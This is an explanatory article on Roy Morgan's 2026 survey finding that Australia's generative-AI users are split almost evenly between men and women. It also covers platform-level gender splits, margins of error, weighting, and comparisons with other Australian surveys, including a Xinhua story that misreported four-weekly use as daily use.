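# Men and women among Australia's AI users: Roy Morgan's July 2026 finding

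## What did Roy Morgan report in July 2026?

On 14 July 2026 the Australian market research company Roy Morgan reported that 50.3% of Australians who use generative AI are men (6.8 million) and 49.7% are women (6.7 million). Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or code in response to a request.

The balance is less even for individual products. Roy Morgan's *AI usage shows an even gender split but gender differences emerge* (2026) reports that, among the country's five leading AI platforms, more men than women use Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Anthropic's Claude, while more women than men use Canva's Magic Studio. ChatGPT, by far the most popular of the five, has a close to even split.

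The July figures come from interviews with 14,646 people aged 14 and over, conducted between January and March 2026. Roy Morgan's *13.6 million Australians now use AI tools* (2026), released six weeks earlier on 2 June, drew on the same interviews and put the total number of users at 13.6 million, or 58% of Australians aged 14 and over. Roy Morgan counts a person as a user if they used an AI tool in an average four weeks, so somebody who asked ChatGPT a single question in that time counts the same as somebody who uses it all day.

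### The company and its customers

Roy Morgan is a private company with its head office in Melbourne. Its founder, Roy Morgan, set it up in 1941 to do opinion polling and consumer research. In 1946, according to Roy Morgan's *History*, it asked Australians whether the Communist Party should stay legal. The company later collected readership figures for publishers and advertising agencies, then expanded into all kinds of market research. Many Australians know it for the Morgan Poll, which tracks how people intend to vote.

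The AI figures come from Single Source, Roy Morgan's large commercial survey. Each respondent answers questions about media habits, brands, shopping plans, personal finances, leisure and many other subjects. Roy Morgan can therefore connect a person's answers across subjects, for example to tell a bank what its customers read and watch, or to include AI users' savings in a press release about AI. Governments, businesses, marketers and advertisers buy the data, according to Roy Morgan's *Single Source*. Customers can subscribe to the database and analyse it with the company's own software, or buy a ready-made profile of the consumers of one brand or media channel, according to Roy Morgan's *Media*.

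Michele Levine, Roy Morgan's chief executive, is open about the commercial interest. In the July release she calls AI users "a valuable demographic for advertisers to reach". That interest probably helps explain which numbers Roy Morgan chose to publish. It doesn't make them wrong, and a company that depends on selling audience data has good reason to get audiences right. Nearly everything in the release concerns who the users of a platform are, which is what an advertiser wants to know. The release doesn't include a figure for how likely a woman is to use AI, which would matter to a researcher who worries that women are missing out on a new technology.

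### Men and women on each platform

Roy Morgan found that 45% of Australians aged 14 and over used ChatGPT, the chatbot from the American company OpenAI, in an average four weeks. Google's rival chatbot, Gemini, had 21%, which includes only people who actively used it and not those who came across Google's AI while using its search engine. Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, which also comes inside office programs such as Word and Excel, had 17%. Magic Studio, a set of design tools from the Australian company Canva for making images, videos or text from written prompts, had 6%. Claude, a general-purpose chatbot from the American company Anthropic, had 3%.

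| | All users | Men | Women | Men's share | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 13.6 million | 6.8 million | 6.7 million | 50.3% | 49.7% |
| ChatGPT | 10,470,000 | 5.2 million | 5.3 million | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Gemini | 4,975,000 | 2.8 million | 2.1 million | 57% | 43% |
| Copilot | 4,028,000 | 2.3 million | 1.7 million | 57–58% | 42–43% |
| Claude | 777,000 | 459,000 | 318,000 | 59.1% | 40.9% |
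| Magic Studio | 1,368,000 | 547,000 | 821,000 | 40.0% | 60.0% |

The totals are from June, and the counts of men and women are from July. Roy Morgan published exact percentages for all AI users and for ChatGPT, but gave the female share of Magic Studio users only as "more than 60%". The remaining percentages are calculated from the counts.

The men and women in the top row add up to 13.5 million, which is 100,000 short of the published total. Rounding accounts for it. Suppose the true total is 13.57 million. Then 50.3% of it is 6.83 million and 49.7% is 6.74 million, which round to 6.8 and 6.7, while the total itself rounds up to 13.6. Gemini has the same quirk, since 2.8 million and 2.1 million make 4.9 million and Roy Morgan gave the total in June as 4,975,000. Both counts must therefore sit near the top of the range that rounds to them, and this pins the male share down to about 57%.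 For Claude and Magic Studio, where the company published counts to the nearest thousand, men and women add up exactly to the June totals. (It follows that the published figures have no third category for people who are neither.)

Roy Morgan's wording makes Magic Studio look more exceptional than the figures do. The company describes a "heavy skew" towards women there and only a "skew" towards men on the other platforms. Yet the imbalance is almost as large on Claude, whose users are 59.1% male, as on Magic Studio, whose users are 60.0% female. Magic Studio does stand out as the only one of the five platforms with a clear female majority. It has 274,000 more women than men, a fairly small gap compared with those on Gemini, which has about 700,000 more men than women, and Copilot, which has about 600,000 more.

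This leaves a small puzzle. If three platforms lean male, two of them with millions of users, how can the total come out even?

About 77% of all AI users use ChatGPT, so the overall split cannot differ much from ChatGPT's own. The overall split also depends on how many platforms each person uses. The five user counts add up to 21.6 million, but only 13.6 million people use AI, because many use more than one platform. A man who uses ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot appears in three rows of the table but only once in the total. Adding up the rows by sex gives about 11.3 million for men and 10.3 million for women, or roughly 1.7 of these platforms per male user and 1.5 per female user. So the male lean of Gemini and Copilot seems to come largely from men adding another platform to the one they already use, rather than from many men using AI where women use none. The arithmetic does not prove this,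 because Roy Morgan did not publish the overlap, and some women may rely on an AI tool outside the top five, which would also lower their average.

### A gender split is not a usage rate

All the percentages in the last two columns of the table are gender splits. They show what share of users are men and what share are women. A usage rate is the percentage of all men, or of all women, who use AI. The gender gap is the men's usage rate minus the women's, in percentage points.

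Men and women can use AI at different rates even when they make up equal shares of its users. In a town of 400 men and 600 women where 200 of each use AI, the users are split 50:50. But half of the men use AI and only a third of the women do, a gap of about 17 percentage points. Australia's population is much more balanced, so a gap that large could not occur alongside an even split among users, though a small one could. Calculating usage rates from the split requires knowing how many men and women there are in the population.

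The difference between the measures matters more for individual platforms, because a lopsided split among a small group of users may amount to very little in the population. Claude's users are 59% men, a higher share than Copilot's, but the gender gap in use is much larger for Copilot. If half of the roughly 23.4 million Australians aged 14 and over are men and half are women, about 4% of men and 3% of women use Claude, a gap of roughly one point. For Copilot the rates are about 20% and 15%, a gap of roughly five points. Around 96 in 100 Australian men did not use Claude, which a reader who saw only the 59% figure could easily miss.

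### Students, work and money

Most of the July release covers topics other than the sex of AI users. About 21% of AI users are students at secondary school, university, or a vocational college such as TAFE, Australia's public training system. Almost 2.5 million students use ChatGPT, 1,045,000 use Gemini and 682,000 use Copilot. Students make up nearly a quarter of ChatGPT's users and about a sixth of Copilot's.

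University students are the keenest group among them, 27% more likely to use AI than the general population, according to Roy Morgan. Over a million of them use ChatGPT, 444,000 use Gemini and 287,000 use Copilot. Since 58% of the general population uses AI, about 74% of university students do. But the general population includes pensioners. Among all Australians aged 18 to 24 the rate is 68%, so university students stand out much less from people their own age.

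AI users also work and earn more than the average Australian. In the March quarter 51% of them had full-time jobs, against just over 40% of everyone aged 14 and over. Their median personal income was $67,000 a year, against $53,000, and their median savings and investments came to $181,000, against $149,000 (all in Australian dollars). The platforms differ widely here:

- Claude's users have the highest median income of the five platforms, at $90,000, and 65% of them work full-time. Their median savings and investments are $240,000.
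- Copilot's users are close behind on income, at $87,000, with 63% in full-time work, and they have far more put away: $281,000, which is 89% above the general population.
- Gemini's users have the lowest median income of the five, at $63,000.
- ChatGPT's users have the lowest median savings and investments, at $168,000.

Roy Morgan attributes the higher incomes of AI users to their higher rate of full-time work. That is plausible, but age underlies both. Relatively few people over 65 use AI, and most Australians of that age have retired, so AI users would tend to work full-time more often and earn more even if AI had no effect on either. The July release does not adjust for age. AI users also have more savings, which is harder to explain by age because they are younger as a group and have had less time to save.

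The platforms with more male users do not always have better-paid users. Copilot and Claude both lean male and have well-paid users, but Gemini's users are about as male as Copilot's and have the lowest median income of the five. Roy Morgan did not publish income, savings, employment or student status separately for men and women who use AI, so the release alone is not enough to explain why the platforms attract different mixes of men and women.

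### Age, and the lack of a later quarter

AI use among Australians varies far more by age than by sex. In the June release, Roy Morgan found that usage was highest among people aged 25 to 34 (74%) and 35 to 49 (72%). It was lower among those aged 18 to 24 (68%) and 14 to 17 (66%), and much lower among those aged 50 to 64 (50%) and 65 and over (31%).

ChatGPT usage follows much the same pattern, with a steeper drop. It is between 58% and 62% in every age group under 50, then falls to 33% among those aged 50 to 64 and 16% among the oldest group. Gemini usage varies less, from 27% among both the youngest group and those aged 35 to 49 to 13% among the oldest. Copilot seems to be a product people encounter at work. Its usage peaks at 24% among those aged 35 to 49, and unlike ChatGPT and Gemini, it is used more by people aged 50 to 64 (18%) than by those aged 18 to 24 (11%). An older user base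 with steady jobs would partly explain the $281,000 in savings. Roy Morgan did not break the age groups down by sex, so an even total could combine a male lean at one age with a female lean at another.

Roy Morgan appears to have published no AI figures for a later quarter by early December 2026, so those for January to March remain its latest. On 20 October, the federal agency Jobs and Skills Australia released its annual report. Citing that report, Xinhua's *Over 13 mln Australians use AI in daily lives* (2026) said that 13.6 million Australians were using AI "on a daily basis", and that 74% of those aged 25 to 34 and 72% of those aged 35 to 49 reported daily use. Xinhua, China's state news agency, did not name the survey behind these figures, but all three match Roy Morgan's for the March quarter. They are almost certainly the same figures, with "daily" in place of "in an average four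 weeks". The error could have arisen in the government report or in the news story, but Roy Morgan's data do not support the claim that 13.6 million Australians use AI every day.

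## How was the figure produced, and how even is the split?

Roy Morgan estimated the 13.6 million figure by scaling up the answers of 14,646 people. Only about 8,500 of them used AI, and the claim that AI users are evenly split between men and women is based on that smaller group. The figures for Claude are based on fewer than 500 people.

### Interviews and journals

Single Source runs all year. Roy Morgan (2024) announced that from January 2025 it would hold about 5,000 initial interviews a month: 2,000 face-to-face, around 2,000 by telephone and around 1,000 online. Three months at that pace would give about 15,000 interviews, close to the 14,646 behind the AI figures. Roy Morgan's *Magazines matter to a clear majority of Australians* (2026) draws on 64,960 people surveyed in the 12 months to December 2025, or about 5,400 a month, slightly more than planned.

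Roy Morgan had reintroduced face-to-face interviews, describing the change as a return. That is hard to reconcile with its undated page about Single Source, which says the company increased its commitment to face-to-face interviewing while researchers elsewhere were giving it up. The interviews are the best part of the design, at least in principle, because Roy Morgan selects addresses at random and sends an interviewer. This is a form of probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection.

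Roy Morgan argues that people are more willing to take part when an interviewer comes to the door, and that interviewers can show them prompt cards. A card could matter for a question about AI products, because somebody who uses Copilot inside Word may not think of it as AI until they see the name on a list. People interviewed by telephone can't see a card, so the same question may get slightly different answers by telephone than in person.

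Respondents can also fill in a journal, a questionnaire they complete on their own. Roy Morgan says it recruits "predominantly" from initial interviews with a probability sample, and contrasts this with the opt-in panels most of its competitors use, which are pools of people who volunteered to answer online surveys, usually for rewards. "Predominantly" leaves some room for other recruits, and the company doesn't explain where it finds the 1,000 people a month whose initial interview is online. This matters especially for measuring AI use, because people who volunteer for online surveys probably spend more time online than those who don't. If a fifth of the sample came from such volunteers, the 58% would probably be too high. The effect on the gender split is harder to guess, because it depends on whether male volunteers differ more from other men than female volunteers do from other women.

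Roy Morgan doesn't say whether it asked the AI questions in the initial interview or in the journal, but the interview looks more likely. The 14,646 respondents are nearly the whole planned intake for a quarter. If the questions had been in the journal, the count would have left out people who didn't complete it, and would probably be well below 15,000.

Tourism Research Australia, a government agency, piloted the new face-to-face survey with Roy Morgan in 2024 and trusted it enough to make it the source of the country's domestic tourism statistics from January 2025. But according to Destination NSW's *Building a data-driven, insight-led visitor economy*, the agency combines the interviews with mobility data, which track people's movements and cover far more people than a survey can. Roy Morgan's AI figures have no second source of that kind.

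### From 14,646 people to 13.6 million

No sample matches the population exactly. If women made up 51% of the population but 54% of the people who agreed to an interview, a survey company could correct for this by counting each woman as 0.94 of a person (51 divided by 54) and each man as 1.07 (49 divided by 46). This is called weighting, and companies usually do it for several traits at once.

Roy Morgan weights its Australian sample to population estimates based on figures from the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS). The benchmarks include sex, age group and region, but Roy Morgan doesn't list every trait it uses in Australia. They change slightly when the ABS revises its figures after each five-yearly census. In November 2017, such a revision added about 61,900 people to Roy Morgan's population estimate, roughly two-thirds of them women. This raised the female share by only 0.05 of a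 percentage point, so a revision of this size would barely affect the AI figures.

Because Roy Morgan weights by sex, the even split can't simply reflect how many men and women were at home when the interviewer called. But this weighting doesn't correct for differences within each sex. If the women who use AI most are also the hardest to find at home, Roy Morgan will underestimate women's use however carefully it weights by sex.

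Roy Morgan then projects the weighted results onto the population. Its counts and percentages imply a population of about 23.4 million people aged 14 and over, so each respondent represents about 1,600 people on average. The population figure looks right. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Labour Force, Australia, June 2026* (2026) puts employment at 14,823,300 people, or 64.0% of the population aged 15 and over, which makes that population 23.2 million. Adding the country's 14-year-olds, perhaps 300,000 people, gives about 23.5 million.

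Whether AI users are a majority also depends on the population chosen. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *National, state and territory population* (2026) counts 27.8 million Australians of all ages at the end of 2025. The 13.6 million users are 58% of people aged 14 and over but only 49% of all Australians.

Roy Morgan gives Claude's audience as 777,000, to the nearest thousand, but this figure is projected from a small sample and is less exact than it looks. One more Claude user in the sample would have raised it by about 1,600, and chance alone could easily have moved it by nearly 70,000 in either direction.

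### What Roy Morgan left out

Neither the June nor the July release includes the question Roy Morgan asked or the list of tools it offered, and both could affect the result. Reading the AI summary above Google's search results is not supposed to count as using Gemini, but respondents have to know that, and without the wording nobody outside the company can judge how clearly Roy Morgan explained it. Adding a tool that mostly women use, such as Magic Studio, to the list could also turn some women from non-users into users.

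The phrase "in an average four weeks" most likely means that Roy Morgan, which interviews people every week of the quarter, asked each person about the four weeks before their interview and then averaged over all the interviews. If so, people interviewed in early January were partly describing December.

The releases also omit the response rate and the number of men and women in the unweighted sample. Roy Morgan's population benchmarks have only two sexes, so it must either assign people who are neither men nor women to one of the two or leave them out of the breakdown by sex, and it doesn't say which it does.

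### How far chance could have moved the split

A margin of error is the range around an estimate that allows for chance in who was sampled, here at 95% confidence. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a proportion *p* gave some answer, it is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

The 50.3% is a percentage of AI users, so its margin of error depends on how many people in the sample used AI. The July release gives a sample of 14,646, of whom only about 58%, or roughly 8,500 people, used AI. For a group that size, the margin is ±1.1 percentage points, so men could make up anywhere between 49.2% and 51.4% of AI users. This agrees with the table of margins at the end of Roy Morgan's *AI usage shows an even gender split* (2026), which gives ±1.1 for a sample of 7,500 and ±1.0 for 10,000.

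Roy Morgan advises readers, in a note just above the table, to allow for design effects. The design effect is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance of an estimate above that of a simple random sample. Weighting raises the variance because it makes some respondents count more than others, and a result that depends heavily on a few people is less stable. If half of the respondents count twice as much as the other half, the sample is only as informative as a simple random sample 10% smaller, which is a design effect of about 1.1. The margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect.

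Roy Morgan didn't publish the design effect for its AI figures, though other companies do publish enough for readers to calculate one. YouGov surveyed Australian parents in March 2026 for *More Screens Less Movement*, which the milk brand Dairy Farmers commissioned. YouGov reported 1,017 respondents and an effective sample size of 928 after weighting, which gives a design effect of 1.1. It also published the full text of its questions. Roy Morgan has the expertise to do the same, as Dorofeev and Grant's *Statistics for Real-Life Sample Surveys* is a textbook by its technical director and a former research manager.

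Roy Morgan's design effect is probably higher than YouGov's. Roy Morgan combines three kinds of interview, which may require more uneven weights. Face-to-face surveys also tend to group interviews in selected neighbourhoods to save on travel. Because neighbours resemble one another, ten interviews in one street provide less information than ten scattered across the country. The last column of the table assumes a design effect of 2, a cautious guess that makes every margin about 40% wider.

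| | Respondents (approx.) | Men's share | Margin of error | Margin if the design effect is 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI users | 8,500 | 50.3% | ±1.1 | ±1.5 |
| ChatGPT | 6,550 | 49.4% | ±1.2 | ±1.7 |
| Gemini | 3,110 | 57% | ±1.7 | ±2.5 |
| Copilot | 2,520 | 57–58% | ±1.9 | ±2.7 |
| Claude | 490 | 59.1% | ±4.4 | ±6.2 |
| Magic Studio | 860 | 40.0% | ±3.3 | ±4.6 |

The numbers of respondents are estimates, from dividing each platform's published user count by the 1,600 people whom each respondent represents.

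Chance is a poor explanation for any of the four lopsided splits. Even with the wider margins, men make up at least 54% of Gemini's users, at least 52% of Claude's and no more than 45% of Magic Studio's. An even split on Claude would fall within the margin only if the design effect were above 4, which would be surprising.

The smaller differences are less certain. Claude has the highest male share of the five, but it leads Copilot by less than two points and its margin of error is more than four, so these data can't show which of the two has the higher male share. The share of Magic Studio users who are women, described as "more than 60%", is 60.01%, and the true figure could as easily be 57% or 63%.

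All of these margins cover chance only. They don't allow for a badly worded question, or for the people who refused to take part.

### Are men more likely than women to use AI?

If men and women in Australia were equally likely to use AI, men's share of users would match their share of the population, which is slightly under half because women outnumber men, especially at older ages. Men's 50.3% share of users is therefore slightly more than 0.3 points above what equal likelihood would produce.

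Estimates of women's share of the population vary by source. Roy Morgan's November 2017 benchmarks put the population aged 14 and over at 9,954,000 men and 10,300,900 women, or 50.9% female. Statistics Times' *Demographics of Australia* (2026) reproduces a newer United Nations projection, for 2026, of 13.51 million males and 13.72 million females, or 50.4% female. That projection includes children, among whom boys outnumber girls, so the female share of people aged 14 and over should be a little higher, probably between 50.4% and 50.9%.

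The usage rate for men is the overall rate multiplied by men's share of users and divided by men's share of the population. With the 2017 benchmarks:

- men: 58% × 50.3 / 49.1 = 59.4%
- women: 58% × 49.7 / 50.9 = 56.7%

The gender gap is then about 2.7 points. With the United Nations projection, the rates are 58.8% for men and 57.2% for women, a gap of 1.6 points. Both sets of rates round to 59% of men and 57% of women. So although AI users appear evenly split between men and women, a slightly higher share of men use AI.

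Is the lead real? The gap is a difference between two estimates, each with its own error. If the sample mirrors the population, it contains about 7,200 men and 7,450 women, and the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.59 × 0.41 / 7,200 + 0.57 × 0.43 / 7,450),

which comes to ±1.6 points. A gap of 2.7 points is clearly outside that margin, while a gap of 1.6 points is right at the edge. A design effect of 2 would widen the margin to ±2.3, and then only the larger gap would pass, and not by much. The reasonable conclusion is that men were probably slightly more likely than women to use AI in early 2026, that equal rates remain possible, and that a gap of more than about five points is very unlikely.

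This test is more sensitive than the one on the split. With the 2017 benchmarks, men would make up 49.1% of users if men and women were equally likely to use AI. The observed 50.3% is 1.2 points higher, barely more than the ±1.1 margin, while the 2.7-point gap is well outside its own margin. The results differ because the ±1.1 includes the risk of drawing too many men or too many women into the sample, which weighting by sex removes. With weighting, the margin on the split shrinks to about ±0.7 before any other design effects, and the two tests agree. The correction is negligible for a platform that few people use, such as Claude.

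The table applies the same conversion to each platform, using the 2017 shares and a population of 23.4 million. A positive gap means that men use the platform more.

| | Men who use it | Women who use it | Gender gap | Margin of error on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any AI tool | 59.4% | 56.7% | +2.7 | ±1.6 |
| ChatGPT | 45.0% | 44.5% | +0.5 | ±1.6 |
| Gemini | 24.7% | 18.0% | +6.7 | ±1.3 |
| Copilot | about 20% | about 14% | about +6 | ±1.2 |
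| Claude | 4.0% | 2.7% | +1.3 | ±0.6 |
| Magic Studio | 4.8% | 6.9% | −2.1 | ±0.8 |

Women make up 50.6% of ChatGPT's users, which is about the same as their share of the population, so men and women are almost equally likely to use it. With the United Nations population shares, women are ahead by a similarly trivial amount. If there is an overall gap, it must come from people who use other AI tools but not ChatGPT.

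Roy Morgan surveys around 65,000 people a year, and using a full year of answers would reduce the margin of error on the overall gap from ±1.6 points to about ±0.8. Because AI use is growing, a yearly average wouldn't describe any particular moment, but that seems acceptable for a question about the difference between men and women.

### How "four weeks" became "daily"

The gender gap is one or two percentage points. Misreading "four weeks" can cause a much bigger error, as when Xinhua reported 13.6 million daily users.

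Fewer people use AI on a typical day than over four weeks. How many fewer depends on how often each person uses it, which Roy Morgan didn't publish. If half of the 13.6 million used AI every day and the other half once a week, about 7.8 million people would use it on a typical day. The daily figure would be 13.6 million only if all of them used AI every day.

Jobs and Skills Australia released its annual report on the first day of Jobs & Skills Month, and Xinhua ran its story the same day. The story's wording about daily use becomes more explicit over its first three paragraphs. In the opening sentence, Australians use AI "in their daily lives", which can mean just as part of ordinary life. In the second paragraph they use it "on a daily basis", and in the third, people aged 25 to 49 are "reporting daily use".

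The agency may have written something like "in their daily lives", which the reporter took literally. But Xinhua attributes the later versions to the report too, so the agency may have made the mistake itself. It might also have mixed up surveys. Xinhua also cites a survey in which over 60% of respondents used AI for information and advice and 39% used it to generate content for work or study. Neither figure appears in Roy Morgan's two releases, so the agency probably drew on at least one other survey, and a writer who combines surveys can easily attach the time frame of one to the numbers of another. The exact sentence in the agency's report would show who made the error, which Xinhua's story alone can't do.

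Other research makes the daily claim even less believable. The Australian National University's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (2026), which presents a study done with Google, reports that under half of adults have *ever* used the technology. That rules out 58% using it every day, and is also hard to reconcile with Roy Morgan's own figure of 58% using it in a four-week period.

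## Do other Australian surveys agree?

The closest independent test of Roy Morgan's finding is a survey that researchers at the Australian National University (ANU) ran with Google in October 2025. *AI Adoption in Australia* (Herrington, Biddle and colleagues, 2026), which reports the results, found no association between gender and whether a person had used generative AI. That fits Roy Morgan's even split. But only 48.6% of the 3,577 adults surveyed had ever used the technology, while Roy Morgan found that 58% of Australians used it in an average four weeks a few months later.

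The two surveys found different levels of AI use. If that is because they measured different things, their agreement about men and women could be a coincidence.

### How the ANU researchers measured use

Herrington and colleagues recruited their respondents through the Australian Consumer Panel, an online panel owned by the company Online Research Unit. Such panels are normally opt-in. The researchers weighted the answers by age, sex, education and employment. Including education was sensible because 66.7% of people with a degree had used generative AI, against 24.5% of those who hadn't finished Year 12, the last year of school. At those rates, a sample with ten percentage points too many graduates would overstate use by two or three points.

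The question covered only respondents' "deliberate use" of generative AI, not their use of products that happen to have AI inside them. Respondents first read a definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Dall-E and Claude among the examples. ITU's *Measuring AI Through Household Surveys* (2025), a presentation from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, also recommends focusing on conscious use, since people can't report using something they don't recognise.

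Herrington and colleagues report "no association" with gender in one sentence, without giving rates for men and women. If half of the respondents were men, the margin of error on the difference between the sexes would be ±3.3 points, or about ±4 with a design effect of 1.5. Any gap among the respondents smaller than that would look like no association. Roy Morgan's figures imply that men lead by 1.6 to 2.7 points, so the ANU result is compatible with that lead and also with no lead. The ANU survey would almost certainly have detected a gap of ten points, and it did detect men's greater interest in new technology.

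For other questions, the researchers used statistical models that compare people alike in age, education and other traits. They don't say whether the gender finding comes from such a model or from a plain comparison. If it comes from a model, the plain rates for men and women could still differ a little.

### The Digital Inclusion Index

*Measuring Australia's Digital Divide* (Thomas, McCosker and colleagues, 2025) found that 45.6% of Australians had recently used a generative AI tool. The figure comes from the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, a long-running study of how well Australians can access, afford and use the internet. Two Melbourne universities, RMIT and Swinburne, produce the index with the telecommunications company Telstra.

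The Index's data is older than the ANU survey's. The Index's researchers date it to 2024, while *Australian Digital Inclusion Index (ADII)*, from the government's health statistics agency (AIHW), gives February 2024 to May 2025. Of the 5,870 respondents, 2,805 came from two projects that surveyed only First Nations Australians, who are about 4% of the population. A national estimate has to give each of these responses much less weight, so its precision depends mostly on the other 3,065 respondents.

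The Index's sample includes people who don't use the internet at all, according to Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues (2025) in *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows*, which gives it a clear advantage over an online panel. The general survey starts from a sample of addresses, according to the Australian Digital Inclusion Index's *How we collect the data*. In an earlier edition, households could answer online or on paper, and any responsible adult in the home could respond (Australian Digital Inclusion Index, 2023). This raises response rates but complicates a comparison of men and women, because the partner in a couple who is more comfortable with technology may be the one who volunteers for a survey about the internet.

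The written report breaks AI use down by age, education, occupation, language and disability, but Thomas and colleagues leave the gender breakdown to an interactive dashboard. They do give separate figures for working from home, which 57.1% of men and 50.7% of women do at least weekly. Researchers looking for an "AI divide" would probably have mentioned a wide gap between the sexes if they had found one. The omission is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the ANU result.

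Newer data should follow. *The Australian Internet Usage Survey* (2026), the Social Research Centre's August brochure for respondents, describes the next round of data collection as under way.

### Higher figures from two online surveys

auDA's *Digital Lives of Australians 2026* (2026), from the organisation that administers web addresses ending in .au, puts AI use at 61% of adults. The research firm SEC Newgate surveyed 2,080 people between 27 February and 5 March 2026, inside Roy Morgan's quarter. It recruited them from PureProfile, an opt-in panel, and counted anybody who had used AI for any purpose.

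The report's pages on AI use don't give rates for men and women. They list people aged 50 and over (40%) and people with a disability (39%) as significantly less likely to use AI, but not women. The sample had 1,027 men and 1,053 women, so a gap of up to four points between them could be chance, and only a larger one would have been listed.

The highest estimate comes from Telsyte, an analyst firm that belongs to the technology company DXC and sells the full study to subscribers. Telsyte's *Four in five AI users now engage monthly* (2026) reports 17.4 million users, or 77% of Australians aged 16 and over, based on an online survey of 2,023 people in April and May 2026. The firm counts chatbots as well as AI features built into phones and other devices, such as Apple Intelligence. Its release has no figures by sex.

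Telsyte also reports more users than Roy Morgan for all five leading platforms. Its estimates include 13.8 million for ChatGPT against Roy Morgan's 10.5 million, 9.1 million against 5.0 million for Gemini, and 2.9 million against 0.8 million for Claude. Telsyte's Claude figure is nearly four times Roy Morgan's, which is hard to explain by a few months' growth. Part of the gap must come from Telsyte counting people who use Claude less than once a month, and its respondents may also be keener on technology than the average Australian.

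The media regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), runs a large annual survey, but its summary of the 2025 results, *How we use the internet* (2026), has no figure for AI use. The summary does show that nearly every adult is online, which matters for judging the other surveys.

| Survey | Dates | Ages | Mode | What counts as use | Overall | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
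| Australian Digital Inclusion Index | Feb 2024–May 2025 | 18+ | Address sample, plus First Nations samples | Recent use of a generative AI tool | 45.6% | – | – |
| Herrington and colleagues | Oct 2025 | 18+ | Online consumer panel | Deliberate use of generative AI, ever | 48.6% | – | – |
| Roy Morgan | Jan–Mar 2026 | 14+ | Face-to-face, telephone and online | Use of an AI tool in an average four weeks | 58% | 59% | 57% |
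| auDA | Feb–Mar 2026 | 18+ | Online opt-in panel | Use of AI for any purpose | 61% | – | – |
| Telsyte | Apr–May 2026 | 16+ | Online survey | Use of AI, including features built into devices | 77% | – | – |

A dash means the written report or release gives no separate rates. The rates for men and women in the third row were calculated earlier from Roy Morgan's split.

### Why the overall rate runs from 46% to 77%

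Growth can't fully explain why the rates rise in the order of the dates, because auDA's survey had already put use at 56% in early 2025, more than six months before the ANU researchers got 48.6%. *AI use surges as Australians embrace artificial intelligence tools* (Lee, 2025) reported a similar figure from Ipsos iris, an audience measurement service that tracks visits to websites and apps. It found that 57% of people aged 14 and over accessed an AI tool in April 2025. That was 27% more people than in March, and such a large rise in one month may partly reflect how the service counts.

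Growth still accounts for some of the difference. Among the ANU respondents who had never used generative AI, about 35% expected to start within a year. If they all did so at a steady pace, the share who had ever used it would have risen by about six points in the four months before the middle of Roy Morgan's quarter. The rise would have been only two points at auDA's rate of five points a year, and nearly ten at Telsyte's rate of more than six million additional users in 11 months.

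The recall period matters most for Telsyte's figure, which is the highest. Of its 17.4 million users, 14.3 million use AI at least monthly, or about 63% of people aged 16 and over. Monthly use is close to what Roy Morgan measures, and comparing its 58% with this figure reduces the gap from 19 points to five. Telsyte's later dates and broader definition could easily explain the rest. The ANU survey's figure is lower than Roy Morgan's, even though it has no time limit, which should have made it higher.

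Leaving out people aged 14 to 17 would only lower Roy Morgan's overall rate of AI use from 58% to about 57.5%. Australia has about 1.3 million people in that age group, and 66% of them use AI, according to Roy Morgan.

This leaves the definition of use and the choice of sample. AI built into other products makes use hard to measure, because many people don't notice it. Herrington and colleagues found that only 54.8% of Australians said they were aware when they were interacting with embedded generative AI. Among those who had never deliberately used generative AI, the figure was 37.8%. A question about using AI "for any purpose" lets people count an AI summary in a search engine if they think of it, while the ANU question explicitly excluded such summaries.

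The estimates differ most for older people. In the ANU survey, more than seven in ten adults under 35 had used generative AI, about the same as in Roy Morgan's data. But the ANU rate was only 17.2% for people aged 65 to 74 and 12.3% for those aged 75 and over, while Roy Morgan found 31% for everyone aged 65 and over. Use by older Australians is unlikely to have doubled in four months. auDA's figure of 40% for people aged 50 and over supports the higher estimate, since Roy Morgan's rates for people aged 50 to 64 and for those aged 65 and over also average about 40%. Perhaps many older people use AI in ways that a question about deliberate use excludes, or the panels recruited different kinds of older people.

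Online surveys miss people who are offline, but this makes little difference because there are so few of them. ACMA found that 99.7% of adults had gone online in the six months to June 2025. This is probably a little high, because only 27 of the survey's 5,990 respondents answered by telephone, according to ACMA's *Communications and media in Australia*. Even if 3% of adults were offline and none of them used AI, leaving them out would raise the ANU figure only from 47.1% to 48.6%. The more serious problem is that the internet users who join panels may differ from those who don't.

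The best Australian evidence on that problem is *Results from the 2022 Australian Comparative Study of Survey Methods (ACSSM)* (Pennay, Phillips and colleagues, 2024), which compares eight parallel surveys of Australian adults. Four used probability samples, reaching people through random mobile numbers or a randomly recruited panel, and four used opt-in panels. The opt-in panels were cheaper and quicker but generally less accurate, sometimes only slightly. Their results also varied more between panels given the same questionnaire, and weighting sometimes made them less accurate.

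The Social Research Centre conducted and principally funded the study, and it owns the probability panel that took part, so it had an interest in the result. But the Australian Bureau of Statistics also contributed money and staff, and Pennay and colleagues acknowledge, against that interest, that the accuracy gap may have narrowed in recent years. The comparison doesn't settle which AI figure is right, because it took place in 2022, when very few people used generative AI, and none of the eight surveys used face-to-face interviews. It does show why two panels could disagree by several points even with identical questions, and it gives some reason to prefer samples that start from random addresses or telephone numbers, as the Index does and as Roy Morgan does for most of its interviews.

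### How many Australians use AI every day?

Xinhua reported 13.6 million daily users, far more than any survey has found. Telsyte counts 5.2 million, about 23% of people aged 16 and over, including those who use AI built into devices. Its June 2025 figure was about 2 million.

The ANU estimate is lower still. Herrington and colleagues report that 8.6% of users use generative AI every day, or about 4% of all adults (roughly 900,000 people). However, the survey asked separately about work, study and home, and the 8.6% appears to cover use at home. Among users with jobs, 9.8% use it every day at work. If all users had jobs and nobody used it daily both at home and at work, the total would be 18.4% of users, or about 2 million adults, leaving aside daily use for study. That matches Telsyte's figure for June 2025, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict, but if both are right, daily use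 more than doubled between October and May.

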